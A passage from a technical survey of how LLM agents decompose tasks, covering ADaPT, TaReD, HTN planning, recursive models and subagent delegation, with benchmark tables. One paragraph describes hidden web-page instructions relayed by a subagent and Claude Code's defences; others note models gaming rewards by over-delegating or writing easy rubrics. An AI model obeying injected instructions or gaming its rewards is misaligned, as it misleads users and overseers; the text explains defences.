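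In the plan-and-execute agents of 2023, a planner model writes the full list of subtasks and an executor model carries them out one at a time. The list is fixed, so one subtask that is too hard for the executor can make the whole task fail. Prasad and colleagues point out that a subtask's difficulty is hard to predict. For example, a mug may be in the first place the executor looks or somewhere obscure.

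### ADaPT: split only after a failure

Their system, ADaPT, therefore waits to see whether the executor fails. A short fixed program, the controller, calls both models:

```
function ADAPT(task, depth)
    if depth > limit: return FAILURE
    if EXECUTOR(task) reports success: return SUCCESS

    subtasks, formula = PLANNER(task)
    call ADAPT(subtask, depth + 1) for the subtasks
    return the value of formula, given their results
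```

The executor is a ReAct loop with a limit of 15 or 20 steps. Its prompt includes examples of basic skills, such as taking or heating an object, and an instruction to report "task completed" or "task failed" at the end. The planner writes a plan, usually of three to five subtasks, and a formula that joins them with AND or OR. Prasad and colleagues keep the plans short because a detailed plan for an unexplored house would be based on guesses.

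With a depth limit of three, the mug task might go as follows:

1. The executor tries the whole task, uses up its steps and reports failure.
2. The planner splits the task: find and take a mug AND clean it in the sink AND put it on the desk.
3. The executor tries to find a mug and fails. The planner splits this subtask again: take a mug from the countertop OR from a cabinet OR from a drawer.
4. The executor finds nothing on the countertop. The depth limit rules out a further split, so this option fails.
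5. The executor takes a mug from a cabinet. The OR is now satisfied, and the controller skips the drawer.
6. The executor cleans the mug and puts it on the desk, both at the first attempt. The AND is satisfied, and the controller returns success.

Only the search for the mug needed a second level. The executor starts each subtask without the full history, so the controller passes on the last successful action. The run that cleans the mug therefore starts with the information that the agent is holding it.

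### The GPT-3.5 results

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT mainly with GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. ALFWorld is a household simulation in text, WebShop a simulated online shop, and TextCraft a game of crafting Minecraft items that they built themselves. Reflexion, one of the baselines, retries the whole task after writing feedback on its failure. The table gives success rates in percent:

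| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ReAct with retries | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

On WebShop, planning everything in advance did worse than not planning at all. ADaPT used about as many model calls as Reflexion and the version with retries, so extra calls alone don't explain its lead.

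ADaPT's success rate rose in all three environments when the depth limit went from one, which is equivalent to ReAct, to two, and rose again at three. ADaPT also went deeper when the task had more levels. In TextCraft, successful runs reached an average depth of 1.9 on two-level recipes and 2.8 on three-level recipes. On the three-level recipes, ReAct succeeded 1.8% of the time and ADaPT 38.7%.

A weak executor, whose prompt demonstrated only the basic skills, gained most. Its success on ALFWorld development tasks rose from 3.3% to 41.7%. The planner and executor can also be different models. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, solved 20.4% of these tasks alone and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as its planner.

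TextCraft is a favourable test for decomposition. The agent receives crafting commands that include every recipe it needs, plus some distractors, so most of the tree is already in the input. A single hand-written method, "get each ingredient, then craft the item", would cover most of it. The language model mainly has to recognise, for example, that oak planks count as planks. WebShop offers no such recipe, and the gain there was smaller. The executor also overestimated its success rate on WebShop by more than 30 percentage points, and each false report of success stops ADaPT from splitting a task that needs to be split.

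### When to stop splitting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measures granularity by the number of steps, *m*, in each subtask. If a task has *s* steps, *m* = *s* means no decomposition, and *m* = 1 means a separate model call for every step. The nine-action delivery could be one subtask of nine steps, three subtasks of three steps, or nine subtasks of one step.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls the best subtask size an open question and suggests that it may depend on model size. Large subtasks give the model too much to attend to at once, but dividing the work into small ones loses context at each handover.

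*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) found signs of both problems in a small experiment. It divided the calculation of value-added tax on a cross-border sale into five fixed subtasks and varied only the number of model workers sharing them. One worker got 72% of the answers right, two and three workers each got 83%, and five got 77%. With one worker, 23 of 56 wrong answers first went wrong at an early subtask, deciding which country's rules apply. With five, 39 of 46 went wrong only at the last subtask, which combines all the earlier results. But the experiment had only 40 cases, and the advantage of two or three workers over five did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. Longer prompts might also explain part of their advantage over one worker.

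In practice, designers use a rule to decide when to stop splitting a task. ADaPT attempts each task first and splits it only if the attempt fails. Suppose an attempt takes *a* units of time or compute, splitting the task and doing the parts takes *d*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Trying first then takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average, which is less than *d* when *p* is greater than *a*/*d*. If an attempt takes a fifth as much as splitting, trying first is better whenever the chance of success is above 20%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, but in a shopping task, for example, the executor could buy the wrong product.

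Other systems decide whether to split a task before attempting it. In *ROMA* (2026), a model called the "Atomizer" judges whether each task is atomic. If so, an executor carries it out. Otherwise, a planner splits it and the procedure repeats on each part. The published pseudocode has no depth limit, so it ends only if every branch eventually reaches tasks that the Atomizer labels atomic.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, replace this judgement with a formula. It adds up five scores for a request, with these weights:

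- length, 0.15;
- number of separate requirements, 0.25;
- number of knowledge domains, 0.20;
- kinds of tool needed, 0.20;
- depth of reasoning, 0.20.

The framework splits a request only if the total score reaches a threshold. Srivastava and colleagues report 23% less wasted computation than when an agent discovers a task's complexity during execution. But the scores come from surface features, such as word counts, conjunctions and keywords. "Fix the login bug" has four words and no conjunctions, so it gets the minimum score for length and for requirements, however hard the bug is to fix.

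A stopping rule can also depend on the environment. In *ReCAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a subtask as primitive when it directly corresponds to an executable action. Their system keeps all levels of the plan in one shared context, because they think that separate contexts, like those in ADaPT, fragment the information. The rule is clear in a simulated kitchen, which has a list of valid actions. In software repair, which has no such list, the system accepts any tool call that the environment will run.

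Matching a subtask to an action can take an extra model call. *HaReCAP* (2026) gives the example of a leaf that already reads "Pick up bread1 from table2", which ReCAP must call the model again to turn into "Pick up bread1 from table2 using robot1". HaReCAP first looks for a match in a library of stored patterns. If exactly one valid action fits, it runs that action. Otherwise, it calls the model as before.

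*StructRL* (2026) uses the planner's prompt to set the size of a kitchen robot's subtasks. Each subtask must be a single event that someone could check physically, such as grasping or placing an object. Researchers have also begun to train models to make decomposition decisions themselves. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to decide when to delegate part of a task, and *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) includes a training signal specifically for how the model decomposes tasks.

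### TaReD: splitting along the lines of the tools

A subtask of a sensible size is still useless if no tool can carry it out. The planner therefore needs information about what the tools can do, but a full list may be too long for it to use well. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications with 457 tools.

TaReD (Tool-Aware Recursive Decomposition) arranges the tools in a tree before any task begins. A coding agent, Codex, sorts them by function into 137 categories, using only the public documentation. An ordinary program then builds the tree and checks that every tool appears exactly once. Each category has a short summary of what its tools can do, and each leaf holds a tool's full contract, which lists its inputs, outputs, and any documented preconditions and effects. A tool with such a contract is much closer to an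 HTN action than one with only an input schema.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a request to look up a project's deadline in an email and enter it in Todoist, a to-do list application. The model starts at the root of the tool tree and opens the categories that look relevant until it has enough information to divide the task. It writes two subtasks, finding the deadline and creating the Todoist task, and records that the second needs a value from the first. If it judges that a subtask needs more than a short series of tool calls, it explores the tree further and splits the subtask again. It reads a tool's exact contract only when it is about to call that tool. The harness stores the deadline under a reference, so the second subtask receives only that value and not the whole email.

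The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld's most difficult set of tasks. A task counts as complete only if it passes all of AppWorld's automatic checks. Each scenario contains several variants of a task and counts as complete only if all of them pass.

| Method | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 29.3% | 16% |
| ADaPT | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD | 69.3% | 48% |

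Plan-and-Solve, which writes a complete plan and then follows it, did worst. ADaPT scored slightly below ReAct, the reverse of the GPT-3.5 results. The gap was under five points with a single random seed, so it may be due to chance.

The other three methods worked with a subset of the tools that a model had picked before the task began. Mao and colleagues also ran TaReD's recursion with different ways of finding tools:

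| Tools available to TaReD | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Subset picked in advance | 51.3% |
| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| Subset that can grow during the task | 58.7% |
| Capability tree | 69.3% |

With the subset picked in advance, TaReD completed the same number of tasks as ReAct but more scenarios, 32% against 26%. Recursion therefore did not improve task completion until the planner had a better way to find tools. No test gave ReAct the capability tree, so the results don't establish how much recursion adds once the tree is available.

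Part of the tree's advantage is that it keeps every tool available. When a model had picked a subset of tools in advance, a missing tool clearly blocked 12% of the tasks. Even if all of those tasks had succeeded, the score would have been about 63%, so the tree probably helps in other ways too. Mao and colleagues think it guides the planner towards better boundaries between subtasks. In an average run, the model saw information on about 34 tools and opened the contracts of about 11. However, exploring the tree takes extra model calls.

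### Comparison with HTN planning

| | HTN planner | ADaPT | TaReD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a decomposition | A method from the library | A model call after a failure | A model call, guided by the capability tree |
| Stated preconditions | For actions, and often for methods | None | For tools, where documented |
| Primitive task | A task that one action carries out | Any task the executor completes | A stage that the model considers ready for tool calls |
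| Alternatives | Other methods, tried before acting | OR branches, tried in the environment | A revised list of subtasks after a problem |
| Test of success | Preconditions hold at every step | The executor's reports, combined by the formula | The model's assessment of the results |

The main gain from using a language model is coverage. An HTN planner fails if its library has no method for fetching a truck, whereas a language model can suggest one while planning. ADaPT's planner prompt for ALFWorld does give the model some help by including six sample decompositions, which act as a very small library of examples.

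A decomposition that a model writes for one task is normally lost afterwards, so the next similar task requires another model call. According to *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), a call takes several seconds, while applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. Some newer systems therefore store what the model produces. *MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory of procedures from successful runs, which resembles a learned method library, and lets the model add any steps missing for a new task.

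Lu and colleagues use a language model only once. It reads 50 example games of TextCraft and writes a Python function that divides a game into subgoals, plus another that tests whether a subgoal has been reached. These functions then help train two small networks that play without the language model. The networks succeeded in 56% of games and took 3 seconds per game, while ADaPT with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 52% and took 164 seconds. However, the subgoals are hard to interpret, and the networks have to be trained for this one game.

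An HTN method for the delivery can have a precondition that a plane is at the departure airport. An ordinary-language plan to "take the package to the airfield and fly it to city 2" has no such condition, so the agent may discover that there is no plane only after the truck has arrived. TaReD's contracts restore preconditions for single tool calls, but no contract covers a decomposition as a whole, and the model still has to determine whether the subtasks fit the situation.

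In HTN planning, the domain description fixes which tasks are primitive, whereas in ADaPT this depends on the executor. A strong executor may complete "put a clean mug on the desk" at the first attempt, which makes the task a leaf, while a weak one needs two more levels of decomposition. The tree can therefore become shallower as models improve, without anyone rewriting a method library. But the task alone doesn't determine the tree, which may differ between two runs.

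When SHOP abandons the airfield, it restores an earlier state in memory, and no truck has moved. ADaPT tries its alternatives in the environment and cannot restore an earlier state. An OR between looking on the countertop and looking in the cabinet is harmless because looking in one place doesn't change the other, but if the alternatives are two ways of spending the same money, a failed first attempt can leave too little for the second.

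Acting also provides information. ADaPT can look for the mug when its location is unknown, while a classical planner cannot plan to take the mug without that fact.

The standard soundness guarantee is that every plan returned follows from the methods and is executable. ADaPT has no model of the world to check plans against, so its guarantee is only conditional. Its report of success is correct if every verdict from the executor is correct and every plan is sufficient for its parent task. Suppose the task requires a clean mug, but the planner writes "find a mug AND put it on the desk". Both subtasks succeed, and the controller reports success with a dirty mug on the desk because it never tests the parent task again. TaReD returns to the parent task and assesses its goal from the actual results, which could catch the mistake, but that assessment is also a model's judgement.

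A faulty HTN method can cause the same error, as when the package stayed at the airport, but people can inspect a method library before using it. Reading a model's plan in advance may be less informative. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found almost no correlation (at most 0.18) between a model judge's scores for plan quality and success in ALFWorld tests.

The agent may not follow the plan, either. The same study gave plans to a ReAct executor as text, and on three of its four benchmarks only 12 to 45% of runs carried out the steps in the declared order. These figures are rough because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed with each other no better. ADaPT avoids part of this problem because its controller, an ordinary program, decides which subtask comes next.

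A complete HTN planner eventually tries every combination of methods. ADaPT requests only one decomposition for each failed task and doesn't request another if that one fails, so it may miss a solution that the same model would have found with a different first plan.

In return, ADaPT always stops. If the depth limit is three and each plan has five subtasks, the executor runs at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 times, or 620 steps at 20 steps per run. A complete HTN planner has no such limit in general, but if it finishes without finding a plan, it has proved that the library contains none.

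## Agents that delegate subtasks to copies of themselves

A symbolic planner decomposes a task mainly to reduce search. It stores the current state and the waiting tasks exactly, so a long task list doesn't make it misread the state. A language model has a second reason to decompose, because its accuracy declines as its context window fills with earlier work. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for the programming agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under material such as exploration notes, test logs and command output.

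Subagents keep most of this material out of the main window. Suppose a job has ten parts, each producing 5,000 tokens of work and a 100-token answer. If a model does everything in one context, that context accumulates 50,000 tokens of work. If it delegates every part, its context contains only its ten requests and 1,000 tokens of answers. This works well when later steps depend only on a short description of the result, as the flight does in the delivery example.

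If a subagent runs the same model and is also allowed to delegate, it can split its own subtask in the same way, and so can the subagents below it.

### A stack of contexts

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), a model delegates subtasks to copies of itself using only two operations. It writes until it produces either a call containing a subtask or a return containing an answer.

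- After a call, the harness suspends the current context and starts a new one that contains only the subtask.
- After a return, the harness discards the finished context and adds its answer to the context that made the call, which then continues.

For example, suppose a host wants to know whether any guest list can obey three rules: Ann or Bob must be invited, Cem must come if Ann does, and Ann and Cem must not both come.

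| Step | Active context | Suspended contexts | Last thing the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole puzzle | None | Call: solve it with Ann invited |
| 2 | Ann invited | Whole puzzle | Return: no, since Cem must both come and stay away |
| 3 | Whole puzzle | None | Call: solve it without Ann |
| 4 | Ann not invited | Whole puzzle | Call: solve it with Bob invited |
| 5 | Ann not invited, Bob invited | Whole puzzle; Ann not invited | Return: yes |
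| 6 | Ann not invited | Whole puzzle | Return: yes |
| 7 | Whole puzzle | None | Return: yes |

At step 3, the top context contains the answer from step 2 but none of the reasoning behind it. In the basic version it doesn't contain the question either, because the harness removes the text of the call. One variant keeps the question in the parent's context, and another shows the original problem to every subagent.

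Yang and colleagues distinguish local space, the length of the longest context, from global space, the total length of all the contexts on the stack. Only the active context has to fit in the model's window, so the harness can store the others elsewhere until the model returns to them.

### What recursion adds in theory

Their theorems describe which problems a model can solve when no context may be longer than *S*, where *S* is at least the length of the input. The last column gives the complexity class when *S* is polynomial in the length of the input.

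| Arrangement | What it can solve | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One growing context | Any problem that takes *S* steps, but none that needs much more than *S*² | Within P |
| One context, with summaries | Problems that need memory *S* | PSPACE |
| Recursion to a constant depth | Problems that need memory *S* | PSPACE |
| Recursion to unlimited depth | Problems that need time exponential in *S* | EXPTIME |

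A model with a context of length *S* can summarise the complete current state of a computation, discard the history and continue, so it can do anything that a computer with memory *S* can do. Recursion to a constant depth can't do more than this, because a fixed number of contexts holds only a fixed multiple of *S* tokens. With unlimited depth, the stack of contexts can hold far more than any one context.

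Yang and colleagues prove the result for unlimited depth by simulating an arbitrary computation. Roughly, to find what a memory cell contains after step *t*, the model calls copies of itself to find what that cell and its two neighbours contained after step *t* − 1, and so on back to the input. Each context needs only the input, a step number, a position and a few answers. Step numbers are short even for long computations, since 20 binary digits can number a million steps.

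They also prove that a more elaborate harness can't beat this simple one in the same amount of local space, provided its models and tools aren't too powerful.

Totally ordered HTN planning showed the same contrast, EXPTIME with unrestricted recursion and PSPACE with tail recursion, because tail recursion keeps the list of waiting tasks short. However, the HTN result is about how hard it is to find a plan with a given set of methods, while the theorem about recursive models shows only that a suitable neural network exists, not that training would find it.

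Even in theory, recursion has three limits:

- **Long inputs.** A call can't use a context shorter than the text it has to read, so recursion alone doesn't help a model find one sentence in a document too long for its window.
- **Depth.** The stack may have to be about as deep as the simulated computation is long, so a million steps could require a million suspended contexts.
- **Repeated work.** In the simulation above, every question leads to three more. A question about step 20 leads to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, questions about the input, although only 441 different questions arise in total. Storing answers for reuse would avoid this, but the basic model doesn't do so.

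### Tests on logic puzzles and Go

The guest-list puzzle is a small case of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values meets a set of conditions. Yang and colleagues used a standard backtracking algorithm to generate traces like the one in the table, then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on them. They used both variants of the basic model, so every context included the original puzzle and each parent kept its questions.

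The trained model answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which were absent from its training, it scored 64%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 88% on easy puzzles, 65% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones. Guessing gives 50%, so 64% on the 100 hard puzzles is only a modest success. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because only the small model was trained on such puzzles.

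A better controlled experiment used Go on a four-by-four board, where the task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a very small network on the same search traces. One kept everything in a single context, one used PENCIL (which erases intermediate reasoning and keeps summaries), and one used calls and returns.

| Measure | Single context | PENCIL | Recursive |
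|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, positions like those in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Final verdict correct, positions like those in training | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The final verdicts hardly differ, probably because a network can often guess a win or loss on such a small board. The differences are much larger for the search itself, especially when it is longer than any in training.

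Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, suggest why a fresh context helps with longer problems. They trained networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions, either from the full trace or recursively, from one context at a time. Both versions were almost perfect on traces no longer than the training limit. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the recursive version scored 99.3% and the full-trace version 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, they scored 76.4% and 9.7%.

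A network that reads the whole trace can learn a shortcut, such as copying a number from an inner calculation that happened to equal the final answer in the training examples. The recursive network handles each subtask in a fresh context, which leaves that number out. Its input for a familiar subtask also stays the same however large the surrounding problem is. Its accuracy fell only on the longest traces, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

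### Keeping the input outside the window

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness for long inputs that stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search or divide the text, and the code can also call a language model on any piece. The harness truncates printed output so that it can't fill the model's context window, and the run ends when the code stores an answer in a designated variable.

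Suppose the input is a list of 3,000 questions and the task is to count those that ask about a place. The main model can write a loop that takes 100 questions at a time, has another model label them, and counts the ones labeled as asking about a place. This takes 30 calls, but the main model writes only a few lines of code and never reads the questions. An agent that had to write each call separately could fill its context window with the requests.

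Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5, a 2025 model with a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. Four sets of tasks made different demands:

- CodeQA asks questions about a code repository of up to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that require several facts from 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
- OOLONG requires a judgement about almost every line of a 131,000-token input.
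- OOLONG-Pairs requires a judgement about almost every pair of entries in a 32,000-token input.

In the table of scores, depth 0 means the code can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call a plain model, and at greater depths it can call further recursive systems. Compaction repeatedly summarises a context as it fills up. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
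|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two sets, the system does nearly as well without calls to other models, so most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode also does well on these sets when the input is in a file. Calls matter more on the last two sets. The OOLONG-Pairs input easily fits in GPT-5's context window, but GPT-5 alone scores almost nothing because the answer requires so many separate judgements. OOLONG-Pairs is also the only set on which extra recursion depth clearly helped, and it contains just 20 questions.

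Greater depth can also worsen results. The CodeQA score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 66% at depth 0 to 44% at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline at higher depths to the model's frequent syntax errors, which also occur inside the calls.

How a problem is divided into subtasks also affects the results. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% and the recursive system solved 50.6%, but the effect varied widely by subject. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included advice on how to decompose the problems, the recursive system's overall score rose to 65.6% and its mathematics score rose to 32.0%. People wrote this advice, which plays part of the role of a method library.

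The average cost was similar to the alternatives, but some runs were very expensive. On BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 system cost an average of $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read the full input would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

These results need not conflict with the theorem that shallow recursion is no more powerful than summarising, even though depth 1 scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs and compaction scored 0.1. The theorem limits all the working text in a run to the length of its context, but the Python session can store far more than that, so the limit doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem also concerns what an ideal summary would allow, while a real summary can leave out details that the model later needs.

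*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain model calls with full agents that can open files, run code and start agents of their own. The main agent writes a script that launches these subagents in parallel, potentially thousands of them. On 199 questions from a version of OOLONG with inputs of up to 4 million tokens, the system scored 81.4% with GPT-5. Published scores with the same model were 64.4% for a recursive language model and 71.8% for Codex. The systems also differ in their tools and prompts, so recursion may not explain the whole difference. Lumer and colleagues did not measure exact costs.

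### Training a model to delegate

Being able to delegate may not help a model much if it hasn't learned how. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed 23.1% of a set of crafting tasks alone and 26.4% when it could also launch subagents. The prompt made delegation possible, but the model still had to judge when to delegate and what to include in each request.

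*Recursive Agent Optimization* trains these skills by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to above-average rewards. Every agent in the tree is a run of the same model. The reward for an agent with task *X* is

*R*(*X*) = *s*(*X*) + λ × (average of *s* over the agent's direct children),

where *s* is a success score between 0 and 1 and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. The second term is zero for an agent without children.

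Suppose λ is 0.4, and an agent completes its own task after delegating four subtasks, three of which succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × ¾ = 1.3. If three subtasks succeed but the agent fails to combine the results, it still receives 0.3. The same rule sets each child's reward, so a child that completes its subtask can score well even if the whole task fails.

The training procedure runs each root task several times and compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other runs. For example, if the root agents in three other runs received rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the average is 0.67. An agent with a reward of 1.3 is 0.63 above that average, so training makes its actions more likely. Trees usually have more agents at the lower levels than at the top, so the procedure also gives each level the same total weight.

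The bonus uses the children's average success because when the researchers rewarded the number of successful children, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. With the average, extra children bring no extra reward. However, completing one trivial subtask still earns the full bonus of 0.4, even if the subtask wasn't worth delegating.

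The researchers used the bonus in only one of their three main tests, Oolong-Real, which consists of questions about long transcripts of role-playing games. They set λ to zero in the other two, TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive, because the untrained model already delegated enough. TextCraft-Synth adds artificial recipes and longer chains of ingredients to the crafting game from the ADaPT tests. DeepDive consists of questions that require a series of web searches.

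| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token window | 24% | 95% |
| TextCraft-Synth, window large enough for every task | 73% | 96% |
| Oolong-Real, average score from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% |

The second row shows that recursion can help even when the window is large enough. Both agents had trained only on crafting tasks of medium difficulty. On harder tasks, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%. A subtask in this game is a smaller crafting task, so delegation gives the model practice at several levels of difficulty. Crafting is a favourable case, since the parts of many real tasks don't resemble the whole.

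Rewarding each agent for its own success also helped. In a shorter training run on crafting, the full method reached 89%, compared with 79% when every agent received the root's reward instead and 75% when the levels were not weighted equally.

The effect on speed depends on whether the subtasks must wait for one another. On hard crafting tasks that both agents completed, the recursive agent took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times as fast, because many subagents ran in parallel. In DeepDive, most searches need the result of an earlier one, and only 1.6% of the delegated subtasks ran in parallel. The recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the single agent on DeepDive questions that both answered.

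### Rewarding the choice of subtasks

An agent can complete every subtask it creates and still fail because it created the wrong ones. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (SERA) therefore adds a separate reward for each act of delegation. If the whole task succeeds, the reward is

(leaves below this delegation) / (leaves in the whole tree),

where a leaf is an agent that did its work without delegating. If the whole task fails, every delegation in the tree receives zero.

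Suppose a successful tree has eight leaves. A delegation that led to six of them receives 0.75, while a small subtask that one subagent handled alone receives 0.125. But if the root passes the entire task to one child, which then divides it successfully, that delegation receives the full reward of 1. The reward measures how much of the successful work went through a delegation, which is only an indirect sign that the task was divided well.

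SERA also changes how agents score subtasks. Before a child starts, its parent writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for success. For "make four oak planks", the parent might weight having the planks at 0.7 and using no other materials at 0.3. A child that fully meets the first criterion and half meets the second scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A separate run of the same model applies the rubric. A child that didn't finish the subtask scores zero.

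Since the same model writes the rubrics and does the work, it could learn to write rubrics that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the researchers run several attempts at the same subtask and check the results with a program or another model. They reward rubrics that rank successful attempts above failed ones.

They tested SERA on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a set of text-based tasks with shared resources and chains of dependencies. All versions used Qwen3-4B.

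| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| SERA without the delegation reward | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Full SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The rubrics account for the whole gain on the crafting tasks and most of the gain on TextWorld-Sync. The delegation reward made no clear difference to crafting, where the subtasks are largely independent. On TextWorld-Sync, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9% but lowered it on medium tasks from 92.6% to 85.0%. Adding the delegation reward to Recursive Agent Optimization without the rubrics didn't help on either benchmark. The evidence for rewarding the choice of subtasks therefore comes from one small model on one set of artificial tasks.

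### Subagents in coding agents

By March 2026, coding agents widely supported subagents (Willison, 2026). These are not always copies of the main agent. In Claude Code, a developer can use a text file to give a subagent its own instructions, tools and model. A reviewer, for example, might have no editing tools, and a search agent might use a cheaper model. The main model reads a short description of each type when it decides whether to delegate. Unlike an HTN method, these definitions don't specify the subtasks, so the main model still has to write the decomposition.

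According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with its own instructions and a task description from the main model. It usually also receives the project's standing instructions and a summary of the repository's status, but not the conversation so far.

When a subtask needs more background than fits in a short message, Claude Code offers a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. The fork's tool calls stay out of the main context, but it starts with all the clutter that a fresh context would avoid. A fork can cost less than a fresh subagent that needs the same background, because the system can reuse its stored processing of the conversation.

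Deployed agents can delegate only a few levels deep. For a long time, Claude Code subagents couldn't start subagents of their own. A June 2026 update allowed five levels, according to claudefa.st's *nested subagents*, and the default is now three. At the limit, an ordinary subagent lacks the delegation tool and must do the work itself. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed Codex's defaults as one level and six agents at once. In the theorems' terms, this is recursion to a constant depth, but the agents can also store intermediate results in files, so their contexts aren't their only memory.

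Products also differ in what triggers delegation. Claude Code's main model can delegate whenever a task matches a subagent's description. According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, Codex delegates when the user asks for it or when project or skill instructions require it. At the highest setting, Ultra, the model can also delegate without being told to.

Anthropic recommends subagents for self-contained work that produces a lot of output and can be summarized, such as running tests or searching logs. It advises against them for small jobs, work that needs frequent discussion, and phases that share a lot of context, such as planning and implementation.

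If a subagent reads a web page with hidden instructions, it may repeat them in its report to the main agent. Claude Code therefore labels each report as the work of a subagent and states that any instructions in it don't come from the user. It also scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages. These measures don't check whether the report is accurate.

Each subagent starts with a fresh context, but by default it works in the same directory as the main agent, so its changes to files remain even if its report doesn't mention them. Two subagents that edit the same file can interfere with each other, as two branches of a plan could in NOAH, but here no critic compares their effects in advance. Developers can avoid this by giving each subagent its own copy of the repository, though someone then has to merge the changes.

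## How errors build up and how subtasks are checked

An agent that delegates subtasks has to decide whether each report it gets back is correct. A low error rate may not matter much in a small tree of subtasks, but a large tree is likely to contain at least one mistake.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the figure is about 0.004%.

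One remedy is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability at least

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is 99.97% here. All 100 steps then succeed about 97% of the time.

Voting on repeated attempts works only if a program can compare the answers. Two model calls may choose the same chess move, but they will almost never write the same code to repair a login page. The attempts must also be proposals without side effects, because attempting a bank transfer three times could send the money three times before the vote.

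The result also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the model always gets one particular step in every hundred wrong and never errs on the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the task always fails, and voting doesn't help because all three attempts give the same wrong answer. But the simple product underestimates the success rate of an agent that can notice a mistake later and repair it.

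The success probabilities of the children multiply at an AND node, but at an OR node the failure probabilities multiply, so two independent options succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If each of the 100 steps has a fallback that works 90% of the time, both options fail in 0.1% of cases, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. But an agent tries the fallback only if it notices that the first option failed. If it misses half of those failures, the task succeeds only 58% of the time. An OR node therefore needs a way to check results, while voting needs only answers that a program can compare.

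### A million moves without an error

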